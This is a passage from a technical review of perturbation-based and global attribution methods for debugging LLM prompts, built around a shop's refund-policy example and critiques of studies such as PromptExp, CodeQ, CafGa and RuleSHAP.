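4. calculate an effect size and a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the substitution had no effect.

This method doesn't need token probabilities. In one example, a person's name affected the answer to a request for legal advice, though it shouldn't have.

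The method averages p-values over the substitutes, but an average of p-values is not itself a p-value. In an example about clinical advice, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. The paper presents this result as confirmation that the model is stable, but it could also mean that there were too few samples to detect an effect.

The method also measures sensitivity to small changes in wording. Replacing "generous" with "kind" in sentence C would probably leave the answer at REFUND, so the word would get a low score. That score wouldn't show what happens when sentence C is missing.

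The scores may not apply to another model. When Rauba and colleagues ranked words by importance, the rankings for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had a correlation of only 0.14, where 1 would mean the same order. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since words with no real effect end up in an arbitrary order. Still, a developer who switches models should recalculate the scores.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a replacement by averaging over every token that could have been in the same place:

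score = log [ *p*(output | prompt) / *p*(output | prompt with this token unknown) ]

To get the lower probability, they average the output's probability over every possible token, giving more weight to tokens that fit the rest of the prompt. For the "30" in sentence A, most of the weight might fall on numbers such as 14, 60 and 90. All of these would allow a refund after 10 days, so "30" would score close to 0.

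A negative score means that the output would be more likely if the token were unknown. In one test, a small Llama model gave a muddled reply to a question about when the Cassini space probe was launched. The prompt labelled the background text "Passage", and part of that word had a negative score. Replacing the label with "Sentence" produced a clear reply with the right year. This single case shows how people can use scores to choose edits, but not how often such edits work.

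Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models, none with more than 1.7 billion parameters, on seven short prompts. The method needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each step, including those within the prompt. Developers can easily get these probabilities when they run a model on their own computer, but those who depend on a provider's API usually can't use the method.

### How many runs the scores take

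*Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to financial text, lists computational complexity as a notable limitation. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible combinations of *n* segments. The table compares the computation needed for exact values with that needed for less demanding methods when the developer runs each version once.

| Segments | Leave-one-out | 100 random orders | Kernel SHAP | Every combination |
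|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | up to 902 | 2,068 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | up to 1,902 | 2,088 | 1,048,576 |
| 500 | 501 | up to 49,902 | 3,048 | about 3 × 10<sup>150</sup> |

The Kernel SHAP figures use an estimate of about 2*p* + 2,048 evaluations for *p* tokens, which *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2025) gives without citing a source. With 10 segments, running every combination would take fewer evaluations than this estimate. With 500, the 3,048 evaluations cover a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so the figure indicates how much computation the approximation takes, not how accurate it is.

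Khati and colleagues thought this would take too much computation for the more than 12,000 sequences they wanted to analyse. Their own method, CodeQ, starts with no tokens and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the probability of the output, until the selected tokens are enough to preserve the model's prediction. On the refund prompt, a sentence-level version would stop after adding A or C, correctly showing that one sentence is enough but not that the other would also be enough on its own. CodeQ doesn't always take less computation than Kernel SHAP, since selecting seven tokens out of 500 takes about 3,500 evaluations. It also involves fine-tuning the model to handle incomplete text, which requires access to the weights.

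When outputs vary, the developer has to repeat the runs. If *v*(*S*) is the share of runs that end in REFUND, its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is:

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *k* )

Here *p* is the true probability of REFUND and *k* is the number of runs. With *p* = 0.5 and 10 runs, the standard error is 0.16. A leave-one-out score is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.22, and a score of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. With 100 runs of each version, the score's standard error falls to 0.07. Khati and colleagues repeated their analysis 30 times for each sequence because outputs varied. Repeating Kernel SHAP 30 times for a 500-token prompt would take 91,440 evaluations.

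Storing the result for each combination saves runs, because the same combination appears in the calculations for several segments. For three sentences, this cuts the number of runs from 24 to 8. Naudot and colleagues show that it also keeps the scores adding up to the total effect, which they might not do if the program runs the same combination twice and gets different outputs. They warn that storing a single output can make the model look more consistent than it is. A developer can avoid this by running each combination ten times and storing the average.

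The runs don't depend on each other, so a computer with enough memory can do many at once. Dong and colleagues needed about 7 seconds to score a 50-token prompt with Llama 2 this way, compared with 4.74 seconds for an ordinary run. A developer who uses a provider's API still has to pay for every run. Naudot and colleagues note that attribution is more expensive with reasoning models because the model writes a new chain of thought for every altered prompt.

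Running each of the refund prompt's eight combinations ten times would take 80 runs. A 600-word prompt split into eight paragraphs has 256 combinations, which would take 2,560 runs. The developer could then split the highest-scoring paragraphs into sentences and score those, but this risks missing a low-scoring paragraph that contains a rule the model should have followed.

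## What attribution scores tell someone revising a prompt

For the refund prompt, the Shapley values are 0.5 for sentence A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C. The sentence to rewrite is B, even though it has the lowest score. A developer who assumes that a high score identifies the faulty sentence will edit A or C instead.

### Influence, fault and remedy

Attribution scores measure how much each segment of a prompt affects the output. The developer also has to find where the prompt fails to do what its author wants, and find an edit that fixes the failure without causing others.

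| Sentence | Influence | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refunds within 30 days | 0.5 | None, since the rule is right for ordinary goods | Leave it alone |
| B: final-sale items | 0 | It should decide this case and has no effect | State that it overrides A and C |
| C: be generous | 0.5 | Arguably too vague | Optional, since editing C alone won't change this answer |

A developer can measure influence by running the model but has to check the shop's policy to find the fault.

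The sentence that most influences the output is sometimes also the one that is wrong. Suppose the prompt contained only A and B, and someone had typed "300 days" instead of "30 days" in A. A customer returning an ordinary coat after 200 days would get a refund. A would score 1, and it would also be the sentence to correct.

The fault can also be missing text, such as a definition of "final sale" or a label that the software failed to insert. Attribution divides credit among the segments in the prompt, so missing text can't get a score.

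### Why a neglected rule is hard to see

If the refund prompt also contained "Thank you for shopping with us", that sentence would probably score 0, just like B. A score of 0 can mean several things:

- The segment has nothing to do with the case.
- The segment should matter, but the model neglects it. This is B's situation.
- The model would have done the same thing anyway, as with "Answer in English" in a prompt written entirely in English.
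- Another segment has the same effect. Leave-one-out gives A and C a score of 0 for this reason.

To tell these apart, the developer has to know what each segment was supposed to do. The developer can, for example, calculate what B would score if it were effective. Suppose a new wording of B overrides the other two sentences, so the model answers REFUND only when A or C is present and B is not. B comes after at least one of A and C in four of the six possible orders, and each time it changes the answer from REFUND to NO REFUND. The Shapley values become 0.33 for A, −0.67 for B and 0.33 for C.

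A developer who expects a strongly negative score for B and finds 0 has good evidence that the model is neglecting the rule. But anyone who can state that expectation already suspects B, so the score only confirms the suspicion. Scoring again after a revision can confirm that the new wording has an effect.

Dong and colleagues, who built the attribution tool PromptExp, describe a case in which Llama-2 classified "It is a fun movie, but I do not like it" as positive. "Fun movie" had high scores, while "I do not like it" had low ones. Seven of the ten developers who saw this explanation found it useful. They could tell that the low scores were a problem because the second clause clearly should have decided the answer. In a prompt with 30 rules, most of the rules have no bearing on any particular case, so a low score on a rule that should have mattered wouldn't stand out.

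A developer may also delete something important because its score is low. Dong and colleagues asked the developers to shorten two programming prompts using the scores, and the developers agreed in 16 of 20 cases that the scores helped. One participant removed an instruction not to use augmented assignment (Python shorthand such as `x += 1`) because it had a low score. The paper doesn't report whether the shortened prompt still produced code that followed this rule. A developer who shortened the refund prompt in the same way would delete B and leave the shop without a final-sale rule.

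### Comparing the wrong answer with the right one

A neglected rule is easier to notice if the scores show what pushed the model towards the wrong answer and what pushed it towards the right one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, produce such scores as follows:

1. They find the first token at which the output goes wrong. Four language models propose a token, and people check the proposals on which at least two models agree.
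2. They choose a contrast token that would have put the output back on a correct course.
3. They take the difference between the two tokens' logits, the raw values that a model converts into probabilities: Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(contrast token).
4. They divide this difference among the input tokens by working backwards through the model with AttnLRP.

A token's score is positive if it favoured the error and negative if it favoured the alternative. In one case, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The alternative token was "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have had a clearly negative score. It did in the larger Qwen3-4B, but not in Qwen3-0.6B.

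This method needs the model's weights. It isn't perturbation-based, as Tan and colleagues remove tokens only to check the results. A developer who can get token probabilities could adapt the idea by removing the sentences of the refund prompt one at a time and measuring the change in log [*p*(REFUND) / *p*(NO REFUND)].

The method was usable for only a minority of failures on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Failures collected | Share usable |
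|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks for agents | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% |

On both IFEval and GAIA2, the most common obstacle was that no single token would have corrected the output. This ruled out about two-thirds of the failures on each. Many real failures may not have one point at which the model went wrong.

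In a set of 57 usable failures from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, the input scores gave no clear explanation for 23. If that proportion held for all the usable failures on these benchmarks, the input scores would have explained about one in seven of all the failures collected. A looser rule for choosing contrast tokens might raise that figure. When Tan and colleagues tried three other contrast tokens in each of 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring input tokens stayed the same.

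Mathematics had the largest share of unexplained failures, even after the researchers traced scores through the model's layers. In one failure, the model had written that 1.0175<sup>20</sup> is about 1.4, then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. A developer probably couldn't fix this by rewording the prompt, though giving the model a calculator would help.

When the scores explained a failure, the most common pattern was too little weight on relevant tokens. On IFEval, this alone accounted for 14 of 20 cases, and another five combined it with too much weight on irrelevant tokens. In this study, a developer who looked only for high scores would often have missed the neglected instruction. The failures came from models with at most 4 billion parameters, and larger models in the same family corrected most of the IFEval errors, so the pattern may be less common in the models developers normally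 use.

A model can also fail to follow an instruction that has a strong effect on it. One prompt told the model to repeat the request and then give product names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model wrote "First" instead of opening a bracket. The words about brackets had substantial negative scores, but other tokens outweighed them. Since such a rule already has an effect, the developer might do better to weaken whatever outweighs it.

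Reading the scores takes judgement. Two of the researchers independently sorted the failures by pattern and at first agreed on only 39% of the IFEval cases and 58% of the EvalPlus cases. After they discussed their definitions, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 83%. Developers with less training would probably disagree at least as often.

### Checking that high scores mark influential words

All of this assumes that the scores measure influence correctly. Dong and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 whether a sentence was positive or negative. They replaced the highest-scoring words with random words in whichever had the higher total score, the instruction or the sentence. As a control, they replaced the lowest-scoring words instead. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the model's label changed.

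| Model and way of measuring change | High-scoring words replaced | Low-scoring words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, embedding similarity | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5, log-probability | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5, token overlap | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2, embedding similarity | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2, log-probability | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2, token overlap | 0.53 | 0.38 |

For GPT-3.5, the scores clearly distinguished words that affected the label from words that didn't. The results for Llama-2 were weaker. Even with the best measure, replacing words scored as unimportant changed the label in 29% of cases.

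One objection to perturbation-based methods is that they test the model on unnatural prompts. Random words make a sentence partly nonsense, and the model might change its answer because of the nonsense rather than the loss of an important word. The control condition is good evidence against this objection for GPT-3.5, since random words in the low-scoring positions rarely changed the label. The evidence is less convincing for Llama-2.

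However, the comparison may not be entirely even. The paper describes checking that the altered prompts differed enough in meaning from the originals, but only for changes to high-scoring words. If the control prompts had no such check, part of the gap could come from larger changes in meaning in the high-scoring condition.

Deleting whole sentences mostly avoids producing nonsense. The refund prompt without B still reads like an ordinary returns policy, but it is a different policy, and removing B may change how the model processes the remaining sentences.

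Another objection is that these tests are partly circular. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) evaluate attribution scores in *CafGa* by removing the highest-scoring segments and checking how quickly the output changes. They acknowledge that both the scores and the test rely on perturbing the input. Such a test can show that a scoring method has found influential words, but not that those are the words to edit.

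The difference matters for a result that looks very useful for debugging. In 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens one by one until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. They had to mask an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 3.7 with a simpler method based on gradients (how sharply the output responds to tiny changes in each token's internal representation). AttnLRP succeeded in every case.

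The paper calls the share of successes the "fix rate" and suggests that developers could use the scores to target their edits. But the model can abandon one wrong token without producing a right answer, and the prompt may need the masked words. By this measure, deleting A and C would "fix" the refund prompt. The test also did not compare the results with those from masking random tokens.

### Trivial words and disagreement between methods

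Critics also worry that attribution methods give high scores to trivial tokens, such as punctuation. Tan and colleagues exclude special tokens, such as the marker at the start of the text, because these often get a disproportionate share of the scores. In *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) reply that punctuation and common words like "the" didn't get high scores in the cases they tried, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

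Some words that seem trivial do influence the output. One developer who tried PromptExp complained that it gave too much importance to words such as "positive/negative" in the question. Those words tell the model which answers it may give, so removing them could easily change the output. Their high scores are correct but don't help explain why the model chose one label over the other. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the answer-format line in every version of the prompt and scoring only the rest.

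Different methods can also lead to different edits. In the comma example, the gradient-based method scored words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean" highest, while AttnLRP favoured "not allowed" and "commas". A developer using the first set of scores might change the requested style, while one using the second would rewrite the rule.

Attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. Leave-one-out and Shapley values disagree about A and C in the refund prompt, but both are correct because they measure different things. The gradient-based scores for the commas are harder to defend. For a developer who wants to know what happens when a sentence is missing, the simplest way to settle a disagreement is to remove the sentence and run the prompt.

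### A high score beside the fault

A score can help even if it doesn't mark the faulty sentence. Tenney and colleagues built a tool that shades the prompt, with darker shading for higher scores. The scores are based on gradients, so the tool needs the model's weights, but a developer would read the shading the same way if the scores came from perturbation.

In their first case study, a developer is building a feature that recommends dishes. The prompt includes three worked examples. One describes a customer who dislikes onions, notes that onion soup contains onions, and recommends the soup anyway: "You have to try it." When Google's small Gemma model is given a quiche and a person who can't eat eggs, it writes that the person might not like the quiche but that it's worth trying.

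The darkest shading falls on the line that says the soup contains onions. That line is correct, and the mistake is in the recommendation after it. The developer notices the mistake while looking at the shaded line, corrects the example and reruns the prompt. The case study doesn't include the new output.

The scores narrowed the search to one part of a long prompt, and the search was finished by reading that part. The same could happen with a long version of the refund prompt. If B came straight after A, a developer who looked at A because of its high score might read on and notice that the model had ignored the final-sale rule. A's high score would be much less helpful if B were three pages away.

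In the next case study, the developer adds an instruction to be clear about whether a dish suits someone's dietary restriction. The model then writes "Not suitable for you", and the new instruction has a high score, which in this case is a sign that the edit is working.

The scores can also change as the developer hoped without the answer improving. In one mathematics problem, the model set up the calculation with the right numbers but got the wrong result, and the shading was spread evenly over earlier answers. After the developer removed some annotations from the prompt, the shading concentrated on the relevant numbers, but the model still got the wrong result.

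These examples use an imagined developer and don't show how often the approach works. Tenney and colleagues themselves describe most such methods as useful heuristics that "do not causally predict model behavior".

### What people thought of the scores

In PromptExp's user study, ten software developers had 20 minutes to rate explanations of Llama-2's outputs. They agreed that the explanation was reasonable and accurate in 42 of 50 cases. For wrong classifications, they agreed in 27 of 40 cases that it helped them understand the error.

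Longer prompts were harder to interpret. A prompt of only 33 words had an average rating of 3.5 out of 5, compared with 4.2 overall, and one participant commented that long prompts might be difficult because they contain so many tokens. Embedded prompts are often much longer than 33 words. Scoring sentences instead of words should help, but the participants didn't test this.

These ratings measure how plausible participants found the explanations. Participants had no independent way to check whether the scores were accurate, and they saw no randomly chosen highlights for comparison. Dong and colleagues didn't ask them to repair the prompts behind the wrong classifications, so the study can't show whether understanding an error leads to a better prompt.

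People can feel much more helped by an explanation than they are. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions with and without its own explanation of an earlier answer. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Attribution scores might help more than these explanations, which were text written by the model, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on users' ratings alone.

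CafGa, the tool built by Boyle and colleagues, lets people choose how to divide a long prompt into segments. It then estimates a Shapley value for each segment, using ten responses to each altered prompt.

In one example, the model correctly declined to recommend a restaurant to a customer who wouldn't eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences showed which two sentences mattered. The user then split those sentences into smaller pieces and found that the words saying steak tartare was the restaurant's only dish had a strong effect.

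Ten people with no experience of attribution used CafGa to create explanations for five kinds of task. Participants with machine learning experience rated the tool 5.8 out of 7 for helping them understand the model. The novices rated it 6.3 for this, but only 3.0 for ease of use.

Four people who work with AI then compared the human-made explanations with ones from two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP, and chose the human-made ones as the most helpful 64% of the time.

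One of the five tasks is especially relevant to debugging, because its prompts contained worked examples with deliberate errors. On this task, the human-made explanations won only half of the comparisons, and PartitionSHAP won the other half. The study made about 40 comparisons across the five tasks, so this result probably rests on around eight choices. Boyle and colleagues could have counted how many people found and corrected the errors, but they report only preferences.

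### Predicting the effect of an edit

Developers would have a better reason to use attribution scores if the scores helped them predict what the model would do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages. A small open model answered the first question in each pair, and GPT-5-mini then predicted its answer to the second, with and without an explanation of the first answer. MExGen produced the attribution scores, and a template turned them into statements such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how much the explanations changed the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer, across three small models.

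| Explanation | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word or short span | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| The model's explanation after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Chain-of-thought before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |

This strongly favours scoring sentences over scoring words. Chain-of-thought did best, but much of its advantage may have come from information about the passage rather than about the model. Llama-3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

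The study is limited as evidence about debugging. The predictor was a language model, and the second input contained a different question from the first. A developer would want to know how the model responds to the same question after the instructions change.

An experiment by Dong and colleagues comes a little closer to that. They added "Give a short answer" to prompts and compared the instruction's score with how much it shortened the output. The rank correlation was 0.33 for Llama-2 and 0.20 for GPT-3.5 with the embedding measure. For the rest of the prompt, it was 0.12 for both models. So the scores gave some indication of how strongly an instruction would act, but did not predict it reliably.

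Removal experiments also can't show, even in principle, whether an edit will work. The three sentences of the refund prompt can be present or absent in eight combinations, none of which contains the new version of B. Suppose two models behave identically on all eight, but when the developer rewords B, one follows the new rule and the other ignores it. Any method that relies only on those eight combinations must give both models the same scores, even though the edit works on only one of them.

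Asking the model for both an explanation and a remedy doesn't solve this problem. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) covers models that judge whether two records describe the same thing. It compares the features a model calls most important with those the model changes when asked for an input that would get the opposite answer. Different ways of prompting didn't consistently make the two agree more closely. Both sets of features came from the model's own claims, but a developer who uses measured scores has a similar problem, because the features that mattered most may not be the ones to change.

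### Whether developers repair more prompts with the scores

None of these studies compared how many prompts one group of developers repaired with attribution scores and another repaired without them. The TU Delft sessions had no comparison group either. *PromptAid* (2023) compared a visual tool for revising prompts with a simpler interface, and participants reported less mental effort and more confidence in their final prompts when they used the tool. But the tool doesn't use attribution scores, and those results are ratings too.

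*AskALCF* (2026) tests a prompt repair, though the repair is based on an analysis of failures rather than on attribution scores. The system answers questions from supercomputer users, and its most common prompt-related failure was asking for clarification when it already had enough information. The researchers changed the prompt and measured the effect on 288 questions.

The paper compares the edited prompt with a fresh run of the old one, rather than with the failures originally selected, because some of those failures would have disappeared on a second run anyway and made the repair look better than it was. Unnecessary questions became less common with the edited prompt, but the system's behaviour also changed on control questions that the edit wasn't meant to affect. The paper concludes that a placebo prompt, with an unrelated edit, would be needed to separate the effect of the new instruction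 from the effect of changing the prompt at all.

A study of attribution scores could use the same precautions. Developers would receive prompts with a planted fault, including some, like the refund prompt, in which the faulty sentence scores 0. One group would see the real scores, another random highlights and a third neither. The researchers would then run every repaired prompt on cases the developers hadn't seen. The group with random highlights would show whether people had benefited from the scores or just from rereading the prompt more carefully.

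## What global explanations show and what they leave out

The traces and attribution scores so far explain one decision about one jacket. The shop may use the refund prompt for thousands of customer requests, and the developer needs to know how the model handles the rest.

A global explanation describes how a model's answers depend, over many inputs, on the data that the software inserts into a prompt. If the rest of the prompt stays the same, the explanation covers the model with that prompt. If the rest varies too, the explanation covers the model more generally. The shop's developer needs the first kind, because the model might treat final-sale goods quite differently if the prompt contained another policy.

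Researchers use the term "global explanation" loosely, for at least four kinds of result. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) adopts a definition by Guidotti and colleagues, in which a global explanation describes how the overall system works, then narrows it to a set of rules that approximates a model's predictions.

| Kind | What it might show for the refund prompt | What it explains |
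|---|---|---|
| Local scores, summed or averaged over many inputs | Sentence A has the largest average effect | The model with this prompt, if every input uses the same prompt |
| Rules or a simple model fitted to the outputs | Recently delivered items get a refund | Whatever produced the outputs, including the code around the prompt |
| Descriptions of groups of inputs with many errors | Most wrong answers concern final-sale items | The model with this prompt, compared with the right answers |
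| Accounts of features inside the model | An internal feature responds to discounts | The model |

The last kind comes from studying a model's internal activity to find features that correspond to concepts and circuits that connect them. This work requires the model's weights and may not provide what a developer needs. Sovrano (2025) notes in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* that circuits don't always lead to explicit rules about behaviour.

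### Adding up local scores with CodeQ

Khati and colleagues presented CodeQ at ICSE 2026, a software engineering conference. The method explains models that write code, in three steps:

1. For each token that the model writes, CodeQ finds a small set of earlier tokens that is enough to preserve the prediction, using the greedy selection described in "How perturbation-based attribution scores a prompt". In one example, the model had written `else`, and the selected tokens included `if`, `self`, `=` and a line break.
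2. It replaces each token with a category. A code parser puts `if` under "conditionals", for instance, and a language tool labels ordinary words as nouns or verbs. The result is a table of how strongly each category influences each other category. Where a token stood in the prompt is lost.
3. It combines these tables across all the prompts, with 30 repetitions of each, by taking an average or another summary.

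The main analysis used 400 Python prompts and codeparrot-small, a model with 110 million parameters. A second analysis used BART-large, which has 400 million parameters, to write Java tests. Both models are old and tiny by current standards.

According to the paper's abstract, grouping tokens into categories reduced uncertainty by over 50%. The paper measures uncertainty as entropy, which is higher when the selected tokens are more varied and harder to predict. Entropy fell by 46.4%, 49.9%, 52.2% and 52.2% on four sets of 100 prompts, so the claim holds for two of them.

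Khati and colleagues take the drop in entropy after grouping as evidence that the categories capture real structure in the model's reasoning. But merging outcomes can never raise entropy and nearly always lowers it. Eight equally likely tokens have an entropy of 3 bits, and sorting them into two groups of four leaves 1 bit, even if the groups are random. A comparison with random categories would have tested the claim. The paper also reports about 9.9 bits after grouping, which is puzzling because the 30 categories it lists can't produce more than about 4.9 bits.

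The other main finding is that the model relied on shallow cues such as indentation and punctuation far more often than on program logic. The table shows three categories from the first set of prompts.

| Category | Average number of times selected per trial | Median probability score |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 36,600 | 0.058 |
| Conditionals | 328 | 0.070 |
| Loops | 261 | 0.092 |

CodeQ selected punctuation more than a hundred times as often as conditionals, but code contains a lot of punctuation, and the counts don't correct for that. Loop tokens had a higher median influence score than punctuation. The counts may therefore reflect what Python code contains as much as how the model processes it.

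The results also changed with the type of prompt. The influence of assertions on exceptions was 0 when the prompt contained a function's signature and part of its code, and 0.49 when it contained only a description of the function. Some of that difference may be noise, because both categories were rare. Still, an explanation based on one collection of prompts may not apply to a different prompt.

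### What 37 people thought of CodeQ

Khati and colleagues then surveyed 15 researchers and 22 students. Participants looked at ten outputs, eight of them wrong, and marked the tokens they held responsible. The team compared these choices with CodeQ's using Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. Similarity was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation. For comparison, two sets of seven tokens that share one token would score 0.077.

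The low overlap could mean that the model reasons differently from people, as the paper interprets it, or that CodeQ selected the wrong tokens. The comparison can't show which is true, because nobody knows which tokens the model used.

Participants also rated how useful CodeQ would be for five purposes:

| Purpose | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model | 89% | 11% | 0% |
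| Interpreting a model's output | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Inferring causes of the output | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| Choosing training and test data | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| Debugging a model | 56% | 22% | 22% |

Debugging ranked last, and more than a fifth of participants disagreed that CodeQ would help with it. The question was about debugging the model, so support for using CodeQ to debug prompts could be even lower. Participants gave these opinions after seeing ten examples. They did not repair anything or compare CodeQ with another explanation method. The paper advises caution about whether CodeQ would help in real work.

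### Rules fitted to the outputs

A different approach ignores tokens and looks for rules that predict the output. Suppose the shop runs the refund prompt on 1,000 past tickets whose right answers it knows, and 50 answers are wrong. Sixty of the tickets are for final-sale items, and the right answer to all 60 is NO REFUND. The model's answers are as follows:

| Final-sale tickets | Delivered within 30 days | Delivered more than 30 days ago |
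|---|---|---|
| Long-standing customer | 12 tickets, all REFUND | 10 tickets, all REFUND |
| Newer customer | 18 tickets, all REFUND | 20 tickets, all NO REFUND |

*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) evaluates a rule by its support, the share of inputs that meet its conditions, and its confidence, the share of those inputs for which the rule holds. "If the item is final-sale, the answer is REFUND" has a support of 6% and a confidence of 67%, because it covers 60 tickets and holds for 40 of them. Adding "and it arrived within 30 days" halves the support and raises the confidence to 100%.

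The most accurate short description of these 60 answers is that the model grants a refund if the item arrived within 30 days or the customer is long-standing. This description doesn't mention final sale. Fitted rules describe what the model does, so they leave out a policy that has no effect on its answers, much as attribution gives sentence B a score of 0.

Sovrano planted rules to test whether such methods could find them. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, explained thousands of topics related to climate, health and gender equality. Each model also rated every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common or positive it was. Software then added instructions for some topics, for example to write several paragraphs whenever a topic was uncommon and fairly positive. The explanation method received only the topic ratings and measurements of the output, such as its length.

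Each model had 14 planted rules, making 70 cases in all. Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, builds many candidate rules, favours those about properties with high average SHAP scores, and ranks them. Its top rule matched the planted one exactly in 40 of the 70 cases, compared with 22 for an older method called RuleFit and none for decision trees. But a rule can be worded differently and still pick out almost the same topics. On a measure that allows for this, where 1 is perfect, the two leading methods scored 0.76 and 0.75.

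In this experiment, the software decided when to add an instruction, and the condition was never included in the model's input. The recovered rules therefore describe the software and the model together. This is useful to a developer, because the bug may well be in the code. If the shop's software failed to pass on the final-sale label for online orders, a rule about online orders could reveal the error.

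The method returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, and a developer has only their ranking to help decide where to start. It can also use only the properties that somebody chose to record. If nobody had recorded where each order was placed, no rule could mention online orders.

### Whether people can use the rules

In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) extract human-readable rules without fixing a list of properties in advance. They explain models that label requests as harmful or harmless, a task that, like the refund decision, has two possible answers.

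GloVE first explains the judge's decision on each request. One model proposes reasons for and against labelling the request harmful. LIME finds the words that affected the judge's decision, and another model discards any reason that those words don't support. When the judge wrongly labelled a request about cutting the heads off some fish for cooking as harmful, the explanation was "harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry". GloVE then merges similar reasons across many requests into general rules.

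The DESPITE part could help with debugging by drawing attention to a neglected rule, but GloVE keeps a reason only if LIME finds words that support it. For the jacket, a developer would like to see "REFUND because of recent delivery, despite final sale". If the words "final sale" had no effect on the model, GloVE would discard the reason the developer most needs.

Across seven collections of requests and two judges, the rules agreed with the judge between 57% and 98% of the time. In a user study, 18 people from the researchers' organisation each saw rules from GloVE or from an older method, then predicted a judge's decisions on ten requests. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE and 58% with the older method, and the difference was not significant. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and the study had no group that worked without rules.

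The rules themselves were part of the problem. On the collection used in the study, they matched one judge's decisions 74% of the time and the other judge's 60% of the time, so even someone who applied them perfectly would often have been wrong. Gajcin and colleagues add that participants struggled to understand the rules.

### Groups of inputs with many errors

Fitted rules leave out final sale because they describe only the model's answers. A method that also uses the right answers can find it. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a group of errors is worth telling people about:

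coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

For the shop's 1,000 tickets, the figures might be:

| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-sale items | 40 | 20 | 80% | 2 |
| Long-standing customers | 25 | 275 | 50% | 0.09 |
| Final-sale jackets delivered within 30 days | 8 | 0 | 16% | No value |

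The first group is the most useful. The second includes half of the errors, but the model handles most of its tickets correctly. The third is too narrow, and its error ratio is undefined because there are no right answers to divide by. Stringham and colleagues had the same problem with a type of mathematics question that a model always got wrong, and they left it out of their charts. A developer should instead put such a group at the top of the list.

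Researchers in one study looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5 among 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labelled with one of 49 skills. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, the stronger model, had only one, which contained 11.2% of its errors. Most of GPT-4o's errors therefore fell outside any high-error group that could be found with those labels, although other labels might have worked better.

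A shop has labels such as "final sale" in its database, but a developer without suitable labels needs a program to find the groups. Stringham and colleagues tested whether four methods could recover groups the researchers already knew about, with mixed results. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common came close in some cases, but IntegrAI, which clusters similar inputs and then describes each cluster, did not come close.

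Adding the model's chain-of-thought to GPT-4o's input improved GPT-4o's results in three of seven comparisons and worsened them in four. The chain-of-thought was therefore not a reliable help in this test, although a developer might expect the model's own reasoning to make a pattern in its errors easier to see.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion from a group

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether automatically found groups lead people to true conclusions. Their model recognised objects in photographs, so the results may not carry over to text. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs and wrote hypotheses about where the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers collected other photographs that fitted each description and counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy on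 them was more than 20 percentage points below normal.

They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses:

| How the group was formed | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| An algorithm called PlaneSpot | 49% |
| An algorithm called Domino | 73% |

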